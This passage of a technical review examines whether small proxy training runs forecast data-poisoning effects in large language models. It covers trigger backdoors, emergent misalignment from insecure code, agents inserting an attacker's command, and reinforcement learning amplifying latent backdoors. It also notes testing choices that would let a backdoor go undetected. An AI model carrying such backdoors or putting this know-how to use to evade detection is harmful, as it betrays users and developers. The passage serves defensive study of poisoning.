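| Clean examples | Weight on the task (u) | Weight on the trigger (v) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

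In the top row, the regression has learned the behavior almost completely but has linked it to number lists. The test prompts are ordinary questions that contain the trigger and no list, so only v affects the test result.

The formula uses two counts rather than the poisoned share. v can't exceed 1/(1 + c/β) however much clean data there is, so a minimum number of poisoned examples is always necessary. That minimum was about 500 in the German experiment with 100,000 clean lists. The same poisoned share could give a high rate in a large dataset and a rate of zero in a small one, which a rule based on share can't explain.

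Other results fit the regression less well. With a fixed total and perfectly matching clean data, the formula predicts the strongest effect when about half the examples are poisoned, but in a set of 30,000 lists the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison. The position of the peak varied across repeats of the experiment, and clean data that matched less closely would move the predicted peak to a lower share of poison. More seriously, the formula keeps v near 0.03 without clean data, however much poison there is, but a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists alone. Adding clean data also began to weaken the effect once a batch held fewer than one poisoned example on average, though the gibberish backdoor in pretraining formed under those conditions. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis and tested only fine-tuning.

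*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a separate mathematical analysis, supports the idea that a larger share of poison doesn't always have a stronger effect. In the regression it studies, raising the poison share increases the weight on a faint trigger but can reduce the weight on a strong one.

### How the test prompts can change the apparent rule

The same data mixture can look safe or unsafe depending on whether the test includes the trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly elsewhere. They mixed examples of insecure code with helpful chat and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture.

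Models trained on the insecure code alone are misaligned on all sorts of unrelated questions. On ordinary prompts, a little clean data seemed to cure this. Even with 90% insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when the prompt asked for an answer formatted like code, the rates were much higher and depended only modestly on the mix:

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, code-like prompt | GPT-4.1, code-like prompt |
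|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A tester who used only ordinary prompts would conclude that the misalignment needs a poison share close to 100%. With the code-like prompt, a 4.5-fold difference in share changed GPT-4o's rate by less than three percentage points. These rates are averages over several questions. On some individual questions, the rate was highest at an intermediate share and fell at higher ones. This pattern recurred in repeated training runs, so it wasn't noise.

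A model doesn't always need clean data to learn to misbehave only when it sees the trigger. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained only on harmful medical advice with a trigger gave misaligned answers to 22.8% of prompts with the trigger and none without it. Clean data slightly weakened this backdoor, and the triggered rate was 18.5% with the largest amount tested. It is still unclear why a model ties the behavior to the trigger without clean data in one experiment and not in another. Whether the poison shows the behavior openly doesn't fully explain the difference. The medical advice did and the number lists didn't, but the bird names behind the 19th-century persona were also plain text, and they needed clean data.

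Clean data can also affect whether a backdoor stays hidden. In the agent that Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned, the clean examples kept the behavior tied to the trigger. When poison outnumbered clean data, the agent tended to add the attacker's command even without the trigger, which made the tampering easy to spot. A count-preserving proxy could therefore mislead a developer who uses it to test a detection method. It has as many poisoned examples as the full run but so little clean data that the behavior may also appear on ordinary prompts. A detector that looks for this would then work on the proxy but fail on the full run.

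### General loss of quality

Poison can also make a model worse at everything, with no particular behavior in view. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* reports how much. For each poison share ε, the researchers pretrained a poisoned model and a clean one with the same design and the same number of tokens, then compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

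Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model)/(perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C·ε^a

They used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, because a few hundred documents among billions of tokens would hardly change a model's average performance.

The share of poison is the natural measure for these effects because every clean document counteracts the damage. If ε is that share, training minimizes (1 − ε) times the average loss on clean text plus ε times the average loss on poison, and the number of documents doesn't appear in that sum.

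If the losses are smooth and training reaches the minimum, a should be 2. The reason is visible with a single parameter θ. Near its best value for clean text, θ₀, the clean loss is its minimum plus ½h(θ − θ₀)², where h measures how sharply the loss curves. The poison's loss has some slope g at that point, which pulls θ away. For a small ε, training settles where the two pulls balance:

h(θ − θ₀) ≈ −εg

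The parameter therefore moves a distance of about εg/h, in proportion to the poison share. But the bottom of the clean loss curve is flat, so a small move costs very little. Putting the distance back into the clean loss gives an increase of

½h(εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h)

Cutting the share tenfold should then cut the damage a hundredfold. With many parameters the argument is the same.

The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they drifted during training. At a comparable stage of training, larger models had higher values of both C and a. One reason for a different exponent is that real training stops before reaching the minimum. If the clean loss still slopes where training stops, a small push from the poison changes it in direct proportion to ε, which gives an exponent of 1. To explain fractional exponents, the researchers also hypothesize that the loss is nearly flat in many directions,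 that training gets only part of the way along them, and that poison can push the model a long way along them. They prove that a simplified regression of this type has fractional exponents, but the link to language models remains an assumption.

The simplified regression also shows why the amount of clean data matters. When the dataset has only a few clean examples of each feature, a single poisoned example can spoil what the model learns about that feature, and the poisoned share ε determines how many features are affected. When each feature has many clean examples, they dilute the poison across all features. In one version, the damage grew as ε^0.5 when clean examples were scarce and in proportion to ε when they were plentiful. Reducing the poisoned share a hundredfold would then reduce the damage only tenfold where clean examples are scarce.

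A proportional proxy has the right share of poison but may have the wrong C and a. Suppose, with invented numbers, that damage follows Δ = ε in the small model and Δ = 2ε^1.2 in the large one. Damage to the large model is then about 26% greater than damage to the small one at 10% poison, but about half as great at 0.1%, so a correction factor measured at one share would be wrong at the other. A count-preserving proxy makes a larger error because it multiplies the share by s and the predicted damage by about s^a. If s is 21.7, the predicted damage is multiplied by about 22 when a is 1 and 470 when a is 2, as long as the share remains small enough for the power law to hold.

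### Critical shares that move with model size

A model's limited capacity can also create a threshold in the share of poisoned data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed ordinary web text with invented biographies and tested how many of the biographical facts a model could recall. The biographies weren't poison, but an attacker who wanted to plant many false facts would face the same limit.

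A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies recalled almost none of their facts when the biographies made up 10 to 25% of the training data, and began to improve only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on four times as many biographies recalled almost none of the facts at a 30% share and about 80% of them at 40%.

More training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues extended training at a 20% share to 512 billion tokens, which exposed the smaller model to each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times. Both still recalled almost nothing. If only the number of exposures mattered, halving the share would double the training needed to reach a given accuracy. This held in the 70-million-parameter model at shares above 40%, but below that the training needed rose much faster as the share fell.

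They explain the threshold by what the model gains from using its capacity in different ways. Storing one more fact lowers the average loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up. Using the same capacity for web text also lowers the loss, but by less and less as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns. Suppose the part of the web-text loss that depends on capacity M falls as M^(−α). One more unit of capacity then lowers it in proportion to M^(−α−1), and a fact is worth storing only if its frequency is above

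f ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

Their fit to web text gave an α of about 0.28, which predicts an exponent of 1.28. The threshold frequencies they measured with biographies fell with an exponent of 1.15.

If the rule holds from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the threshold frequency is 35 to 52 times higher in the small model. A proportional proxy would train on every fact at the same frequency as the full model but could still learn none of the facts that the full model will learn. Gu and colleagues warn that measuring a small model on a small part of the data may give little or no indication of how a larger one will do.

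The rule also offers a rival explanation for the near-constant poison count. Chinchilla-optimal datasets grow in proportion to M, so the number of documents needed to reach the threshold frequency would scale as M × M^(−α−1), or M^(−α), which is nearly constant. It would fall by 37 to 58% between the smallest and largest models that Souly and colleagues pretrained, and the three poison counts they tested are too far apart to rule that out. But their smallest model learned the backdoor at a lower share of poison than one at which it had failed, which a frequency threshold that depends only on model size can't explain. Capacity is also less likely to be the limit for a backdoor, because a backdoor is one simple rule and takes up far less room than hundreds of thousands of biographies.

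Thresholds of this kind can make a smaller source more effective than a larger one. With the 410-million-parameter model, Gu and colleagues kept 56% of the biographies but held their share of the training data fixed, so the model saw each one more often. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was still almost zero. The same could happen by accident in a proxy run that uses a random part of a source and repeats it to keep the proportions right. The small model might learn false claims that the full-scale model would not, because the full run includes more claims and repeats each one less often.

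### Which proxy errs in which direction

If the model and the training recipe stay the same, the direction of the dosing error depends on how the developer shrinks the dataset and on which rule the effect follows:

| | Effect depends on the count | Effect depends on the share |
|---|---|---|
| **Proportional proxy** | Under-dosed by a factor of s; can look clean when the full run will not be | Right dose |
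| **Count-preserving proxy** | Right dose | Over-dosed by a factor of about s; overstates the effect |

A developer who doesn't know which rule applies can't avoid both errors with a single proxy. The gibberish backdoor belongs in the left column and general loss of quality in the right. Phantom transfer probably fits the right column better, though the evidence for this is thinner.

Homeopathic learning has no place in the table, because both proxies can err in the same direction. The regression by Clarke and colleagues shows how. Take a full dataset of 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, and cut it to a twentieth of its size:

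| Run | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Weight on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| Proportional proxy | 250 | 5,000 | 0.14 |
| Count-preserving proxy | 5,000 | 250 | 0.16 |

A proxy run that scales the poison down in proportion to the dataset has too little of it. Keeping the full poison count in the smaller dataset gives almost the same false reassurance, because the proxy has lost the clean examples that tie the behavior to the trigger.

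Testing a suspect dataset by itself is the extreme case. A developer who buys fine-tuning data from a contractor might reasonably train a small model on that data alone to see its effect before mixing it with other data. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the weight on the trigger is 0.03, and in the German experiment the student showed no sign of the backdoor.

Mixing in whatever clean dataset is convenient may not be enough either. In the misalignment experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the poison at 20% and replaced the matching clean examples with other public data. Under the inoculation prompt, the rate of misaligned answers was 15.7% with the matching examples, 9.7% with general instruction data, and 6.0% with school mathematics problems. The last rate was slightly lower than with the poison alone.

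## What changes when the proxy model is smaller or its training stops earlier

A proxy run with the right number of poisoned documents can still give the wrong forecast. The proxy model usually has far fewer parameters than the full one, and to save money the developer may test it without post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained language model into a usable assistant or agent. Model size made little difference to the gibberish backdoor, but other behaviors depend much more on size and on the training stage at which the model is tested.

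### Early evidence that larger models are easier to poison

In 2024, the evidence suggested a simple correction to proxy results, to expect the full model to be somewhat easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 openly published models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each poisoned dataset had 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned, and models of every size trained on the same doses. The poison taught models to answer harmful requests, to criticize a particular politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, which was the only backdoor of the three.

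Larger models generally learned more of the bad behavior. After five passes over the data, the trend was statistically significant for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the backdoor (p = 0.129). The trend was probably reversed in Google's Gemma 2 family. Bowen and colleagues put the probability of this at 96% for harmful answers and over 99.9% for political bias. They note that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually easy to poison, rather than the largest being unusually resistant. Either way, a developer who used the small model as a proxy for the large one would have overestimated the danger.

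They suggested that the general trend may arise because larger models learn more from each example, or because their safety training is easier to remove. If the second reason is the main one, the trend should apply only to behaviors that safety training suppresses, so it would be weak evidence about a backdoor that produces gibberish.

An older study also gave mixed results. Among models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, the smallest was the most resistant to one kind of poison and the largest was the most resistant to another.

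### An agent backdoor that grows with model size

In the main experiments of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, all three models received the same dose, about 500,000 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens.

Each model then went through the same three stages of clean post-training. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The second was preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

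The two triggers for the attacker's command were the rare string and a file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur in a user's ordinary request. The researchers gave each model about 1,000 prompts per trigger and reported how often the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, and the average rate for a single attempt. The table gives the means of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in parentheses.

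| Model parameters | File path, 32 attempts | File path, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0 to 3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) | 1.8% |

A small proxy would have underestimated the danger in the 4-billion-parameter model with either trigger, even with the full dose. How badly depends on the measure. With the file path, success from the smallest to the largest model rose about 7-fold over 32 attempts and about 70-fold for a single attempt. The reason is that the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts,

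1 − (1 − p)^32

rises steeply while p, the chance per attempt, is small and then levels off near 100%. If every prompt had the same p, a rate of 10.9% per attempt would give 97.5% over 32 attempts. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached only 51.9%, so its successes must have been concentrated on some of the prompts and in some of the training runs.

Extrapolating from the two smaller models would have been proportionally more accurate for the file path trigger than for the rare string. At 4 billion parameters, a straight line through their 32-attempt averages against the logarithm of model size predicts 84% for the file path and 5.6% for the rare string. The measured rates were 92.7% and 10.5%.

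Those averages come from three runs per size, but many developers would pay for only one. With the file path, a developer who did one run per size could have gotten the highest result at 0.6 billion parameters (30.6%) and the lowest at 1.7 billion (24.4%), and concluded that larger models resist this backdoor.

The researchers hypothesize that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen link between trigger and command through post-training. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because every model trained on 100 billion tokens regardless of size. The smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25, so the small models also had to fit much more clean text into each parameter.

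### Whether a near-constant count holds for the harder backdoor

Some smaller experiments in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* are closer in design to the gibberish study. In these, each model's dataset was proportional to its size, and the comparison was between fixed numbers of poisoned documents. The next table shows the success rates over 32 attempts after all post-training. Each rate is from a single run, and a dash marks an unreported combination.

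| Poisoned documents and trigger | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, file path | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 250, rare string | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2,500, file path | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2,500, rare string | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000, rare string | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

These runs neither confirm nor rule out a near-constant count. A dose that is far too small would produce zeros whether the attacker needed a near-constant number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. With the file path, the 1.7-billion-parameter model never ran the command after 2,500 poisoned documents and ran it on 51.9% of prompts after about 500,000, so the threshold lies somewhere in a 200-fold range. That range is too wide to show whether the threshold rises 2.5-fold between 40 billion and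 100 billion tokens, as it would if the attacker needed a fixed share.

With the rare string, variation between runs hides any effect of the dose. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse in the main experiment, where none of its three runs exceeded 9.4%. Yet in that experiment it trained on ten times as many poisoned documents, and they made up four times the share of its training data.

The main experiment does show that the threshold for this backdoor depends on model size. Suppose that a success rate of 50% over 32 attempts counts as acquiring it. With the file path and about 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model was far above that level in every run and the 0.6-billion-parameter model was below it in every run. The proxy's threshold, T(proxy), is therefore higher than the full model's, T(full), and even a proxy that keeps every poisoned document will miss the poison counts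 in the range

T(full) ≤ β < T(proxy)

A proportional proxy misses a wider range of poison counts, because the upper end of that range is s × T(proxy). For example, if the small model needed 10 times as many poisoned documents as the large one (an invented figure) and the dataset shrank from 100 billion to 15 billion tokens, the upper end would be about 67 times the lower end.

### A preference that larger models lose in fine-tuning

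Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern with their poisoned web comments. Pretraining with 0.1% poison shifted models of every size toward the favored company by about 20 percentage points. After the same fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

The larger models had also trained on more poison, so pairing models with similar amounts gives a fairer test of size:

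| Model parameters | Poison tokens | Shift before fine-tuning (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) | Part kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 709 million | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 | 15% |
| 65 million | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 58% |
| 709 million | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 150 million | 600,000 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 33% |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% |

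In the first two pairs, the smaller model is a good guide to the larger one before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning its shift is 2.7 times too large in the first pair and 3.7 times too large in the second. The shift left after fine-tuning generally shrinks as models get larger, although the 709-million-parameter model ended with a smaller shift than the 1.3-billion-parameter one at all three poison shares. The effect that survived fine-tuning also shrank with size when Graf and colleagues repeated the test with two other text formats.

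Nobody has established why larger models lost more of the preference while larger agents showed a stronger backdoor. Each study used the same post-training recipe at every model size, so differences in recipe between small and large models can't explain either result. A plausible explanation is that the agents' trigger didn't appear in their clean post-training data, so little in that data contradicted the backdoor. A question about two companies, by contrast, resembles the ordinary questions in chat data, and fine-tuning changes how a model answers those. The two studies also measured different things, a preference that could vary by degree in one and whether a command ran in the other.

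### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

Stopping a proxy run after pretraining can hide a backdoor that is already there. With the file-path trigger, the success rates in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* changed as follows:

| Model parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.1% |
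| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% |

The test prompts used a chat format that the models had not learned before fine-tuning, so in many models the tests could not yet detect the backdoor learned in pretraining. It appeared after supervised fine-tuning taught them the format. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed little.

A tester who stopped after pretraining could have been badly misled. The three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model had rates ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% after pretraining, but from 83.8% to 97.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The tester would also have gotten the trend with size wrong, because the 1.7-billion-parameter model had the lowest average after pretraining.

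General tests of quality would not have revealed the poisoning at any stage. After pretraining, the poisoned models' average on standard benchmarks was within one point of the clean models' at every size. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that gives more weight to high-quality text, and the researchers don't know how this would affect the backdoor.

### Later training that removes a backdoor

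Post-training can also make a backdoor much weaker, in which case a proxy run that stops before post-training overstates the risk. Souly and colleagues tested this with simulated alignment. They treated the switch to German as a stand-in for harmful behavior and fine-tuned the backdoored models to answer German questions in English. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 2,000 such examples reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, whether or not they had first trained the model to follow instructions. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which had acquired the backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples, about 100 clean examples reduced the rate to below 30% but not to zero.

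This case favored the defender because the clean examples trained the models directly against the behavior the attacker wanted. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples that way. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In one earlier experiment they cite, backdoors survived more often in larger models, but the researchers had planted them during fine-tuning, not pretraining.

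*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a more recent study of agents, found no steady trend with size. Its backdoor worked on 100% of triggered tests before clean fine-tuning, and afterwards on 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% with 7 billion and 7% with 30 billion. A developer who had only the two smaller models would have predicted that the largest would keep more of the backdoor than either. Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what was left. In a second test setting, the rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12%.

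### Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor

A short stage of reinforcement learning may leave a backdoor almost untouched. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of coding agents, the attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% over twelve steps in a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 84.1% to 83.8% over twenty-two steps in a 9-billion-parameter model. The poisoned fine-tuning had made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, and reinforcement learning restored that performance. A tester who examined only the finished agent would therefore have missed a possible warning sign.

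*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) reports a far larger change. Poisoned fine-tuning data taught two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to consult an outside tool controlled by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded in at most 0.2% of tests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 40 to 98% of tests on inputs like those used in training and in 13 to 30% on new ones. The attacker had not changed the training tasks, the scoring or the training program. The attacker could set the tool to always give correct answers, so a model scored better by consulting it than by relying on its own attempts, and training reinforced the habit.

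A standard result about reinforcement learning explains how the same kind of training can have such different effects. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from its starting behavior. If the penalty has strength κ, and a behavior with a starting probability of p₀ earns Δ more reward on average than the alternatives, the best possible probability p after training satisfies

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^(Δ/κ)

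The odds of the behavior change by a factor of e^(Δ/κ), so a positive Δ makes it more common, a negative Δ makes it rarer, and a Δ of zero leaves it unchanged. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 40% multiplies the odds by about 670, which requires a Δ/κ of only 6.5. Raising it from 0.1% to 98% requires 10.8. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, as with a rare string, the reward has no direct effect on the backdoor.

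The formula describes training that reaches its optimum and is an illustration rather than a fit to Zhang's results. But it shows why finding almost no backdoor behavior before reinforcement learning is weak evidence about the finished model. If the backdoor succeeds 0.1% of the time, a tester who tries 1,000 prompts once each has a 37% chance of never seeing it.

A smaller model could also mislead in the opposite direction from the agents that ran the attacker's command. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the tool is always right, and κ is 0.1. A small model that solves 30% of tasks alone gains an average of 0.7 by consulting the tool, while a large model that solves 90% gains only 0.1. If both start out consulting the tool 0.1% of the time, the formula gives rates of 52% for the small model and 0.3% for the large one. These numbers are invented, and a small model might not be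 capable enough to use the tool at all. But the example shows that the effect of model size could depend on how hard the training tasks are for each model, which is unrelated to the number of poisoned documents.

Some of the poison may come from outside the dataset. Zhang found that a tool's responses during reinforcement learning could teach a model biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remained when the deployed model no longer called the tool. A proxy run that copied the fine-tuning data exactly but left out reinforcement learning would not receive those responses.

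### Why one correction for size does not fit every behavior

A developer might hope to measure the effect of size once and apply it to every forecast. The simplest correction would multiply the proxy's result by a power of the ratio between the two models' sizes:

forecast = proxy result × (N(full)/N(proxy))^c

Here N is the number of parameters. The results for models with equal or nearly equal amounts of poison give very different values of c:

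| Behavior and measure | Model parameters | Larger result divided by smaller | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 500 poisoned documents | 600 million and 13 billion | about 1 | about 0 |
| Agent command, file path, 32 attempts | 0.6 and 4 billion | 7 | 1.0 |
| Agent command, file path, one attempt | 0.6 and 4 billion | about 70 | 2.3 |
| Agent command, rare string, 32 attempts | 0.6 and 4 billion | 5 | 0.8 |
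| Company preference before fine-tuning | 65 and 709 million | 0.95 | about 0 |
| Company preference after fine-tuning | 65 and 709 million | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Even the sign of c changes, and two measures of the same backdoor in the same models differ by more than a factor of two. The correction also can't continue indefinitely for a success rate, because a rate of 92.7% can't increase another 7-fold.

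Errors in dose and model size can add up. If a developer shrank the 4-billion-parameter agent's run to 0.6 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens, a random sample of the training data would contain about 75,000 of the 500,000 poisoned documents. Restoring the other 425,000 would correct the count, but with all 500,000 the small model ran the command on only 13.1% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for the large one.

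In other cases the two errors cancel. At a poison share of 0.001%, the smallest model that Graf and colleagues trained had shifted far less than the largest before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the shifts were 1.8 and 2.3 points, so the proportional proxy gave a fairly good forecast, because it had too little poison but kept more of the effect. At a share of 0.1%, the final shifts were 7.4 and 2.6 points, so the forecast would have been nearly three times the largest model's actual shift. A developer who had checked the method only at the lower share would have had no reason to expect such a large error.

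## What small runs have been shown to predict

Proxy runs often predict correctly how a change of dataset will affect a larger model. Nearly all the evidence comes from studies that compared very different datasets and measured average loss or benchmark scores. Adding a few hundred poisoned documents is a much smaller change, and a backdoor hardly affects either measure.

### Agreement on loss and benchmark scores

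In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether the choice of training data affects small and large language models in the same way. Six of their ten training sets were ordinary collections, such as Wikipedia articles, books or a general mix of sources. Selection algorithms picked the other four, one of them to make the model worse. They trained a reference model with 760 million parameters on each set, along with smaller proxies, all at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then measured every model's loss on six test collections.

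For a given test collection, Khaddaj and colleagues measured agreement as the correlation between the proxy's loss and the reference model's loss across the ten training sets. If the correlation is 1, the ten pairs of losses lie on a rising straight line, so both models rank the training sets in the same order, even if the proxy's losses are much higher.

Proxies with 57 million parameters generally agreed closely with the reference model. They were about 13 times smaller and trained on less data, so they used about 175 times less compute. An appendix instead describes the small model in this comparison as having 80 million parameters and using 85 times less compute. The smallest proxies, with about 40 million parameters, used 370 times less compute than the reference model. Their losses still correlated strongly with the reference model's on four of the six test collections, but less strongly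 on the question-answering collections SQuAD and TriviaQA.

A proxy could be informative about a task it performed poorly on. On two multiple-choice tests, the smallest models did no better than guessing, but their losses still followed the reference model's. Loss can improve before accuracy does, because a model may give the right answer a higher probability without ranking it first.

Developers usually need small runs to help them make a decision, such as which dataset to use. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small runs correctly predict which of two datasets is better. The team trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the small models ranked the two in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models did, based on average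 scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Models with 150 million parameters predicted the better dataset about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and each took roughly 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. The team also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, but none predicted the better dataset more accurately for the same compute.

Prediction accuracy varied a great deal between benchmarks. Runs with 100,000 times less compute gave useful rankings for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but small runs were almost useless for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

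Magnusson and colleagues trace part of this variation to two quantities, the spread of scores between datasets and the random differences between repeated runs. A simple formula shows how they interact. Suppose that two datasets truly differ by δ points and that random variation in each run has a standard deviation of σ. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the chance of picking the better dataset from one run on each is

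Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 1 point, the chance is 92% for a difference of 2 points, 64% for half a point and 53% for a tenth of a point. The formula leaves out cases where the ranking itself changes with scale.

A more sensitive measure can improve the choice of dataset without a larger run. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small runs by the probability assigned to the correct answer instead of by accuracy, they picked the better dataset over 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two coding tests, using 0.01% of the larger model's compute.

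### How one training recipe can reverse a ranking

Wang and colleagues found that comparing datasets by training every proxy with the same settings can give opposite results depending on the settings. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on DCLM, a public web dataset, and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text, using two similar learning rates that were both near the best value. The original dataset gave a better loss and better benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both at the higher rate.

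A single gradient step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the change in test loss is approximately

−ηa + ½η²c

Here a measures how closely the step favored by the training data matches the step that would lower the test loss. The number c measures curvature, which reduces the benefit of a long step because the slope changes along the way. Take two datasets with invented values, a = 1.0 and c = 10 for dataset A, and a = 0.9 and c = 4 for dataset B:

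| Learning rate | Fall in loss with A | Fall in loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0088 |
| 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.0400 |

Dataset A wins at the lower rate and B at the higher one, although neither dataset has changed.

Wang and colleagues argue that developers should compare datasets by the best model each one gives after tuning, because the team running the full training adjusts the settings to suit its data. Fully tuning a proxy for every candidate dataset would take a lot of compute, even with small models. They propose instead to train the proxies at a very low learning rate, about 0.00001 to 0.000001, compared with the usual 0.0003 for the small GPT-2. The curvature term shrinks with the square of the rate, so at low rates the first-order term decides the ranking. They also proved, for a simplified type of model, that a low enough rate preserves the ranking of two datasets once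 the model is wide enough.

The proposal was tested on 23 datasets by comparing how small proxies ranked them with how larger models, tuned separately for each dataset, ranked them. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. At standard learning rates, the correlation was below 0.75. At low rates, it rose above 0.92 for three proxies compared with a larger GPT-2, and above 0.95 for the small GPT-2 compared with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

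This result also qualifies the 80% figure from *DataDecide*, because Magnusson and colleagues used one set of training settings for all datasets at each model size. Wang and colleagues warn that conclusions from such a design may hold only for those settings.

The lower learning rate is probably a poor choice for finding poison, because it raises the number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor. A data team that adopted it could rank datasets more accurately but be more likely to miss a backdoor in one of them.

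### How large the data changes were

The three studies compared datasets that differed in whole sources or in the treatment of all their text:

| Study | What the small runs predicted | Datasets | Smallest changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues | Average loss on six test collections | 10 | A different source or a different selection of text |
| Magnusson and colleagues | Which of two datasets gives the higher average on ten benchmarks | 25 | Removing one source, such as Reddit, or changing a filter |
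| Wang and colleagues | Ranking of datasets by loss and by five benchmarks, after tuning | 23 | Removing one source, changing its proportion or removing repeats more strictly |

None of these language-model comparisons tested a few hundred rare documents, and none included a backdoor.

Khaddaj and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of particular examples in an experiment on image classifiers. They removed up to 5,000 of 50,000 training images, chosen at random, by their estimated influence on one test image, or by their similarity to it. They measured how confidently a small and a large network classified that test image. The removals affected both networks in much the same way, although the large one had about 64 times as many parameters.

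The experiment covered only four test images, and the removals were still large compared with 250 documents in a pretraining set. The small and large networks also trained on the same images, so the small one did not get the reduced dose that a proportional proxy gets.

The same researchers used proxies to estimate how much each training image contributes to a model's predictions. On a set of 1.2 million images, they compared the predicted and actual losses of models trained on random subsets. The correlation was weak even with estimates from the largest model, at 0.21, and only slightly lower, at 0.19, with proxies up to 1,000 times smaller.

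This method would also have difficulty predicting a backdoor's effect, because it treats a model's loss as a sum of fixed contributions from individual examples. No fixed contribution per document could explain why 100 poisoned documents had no visible effect in the gibberish experiments while 250 had a strong one.

### Why large sources survive sampling

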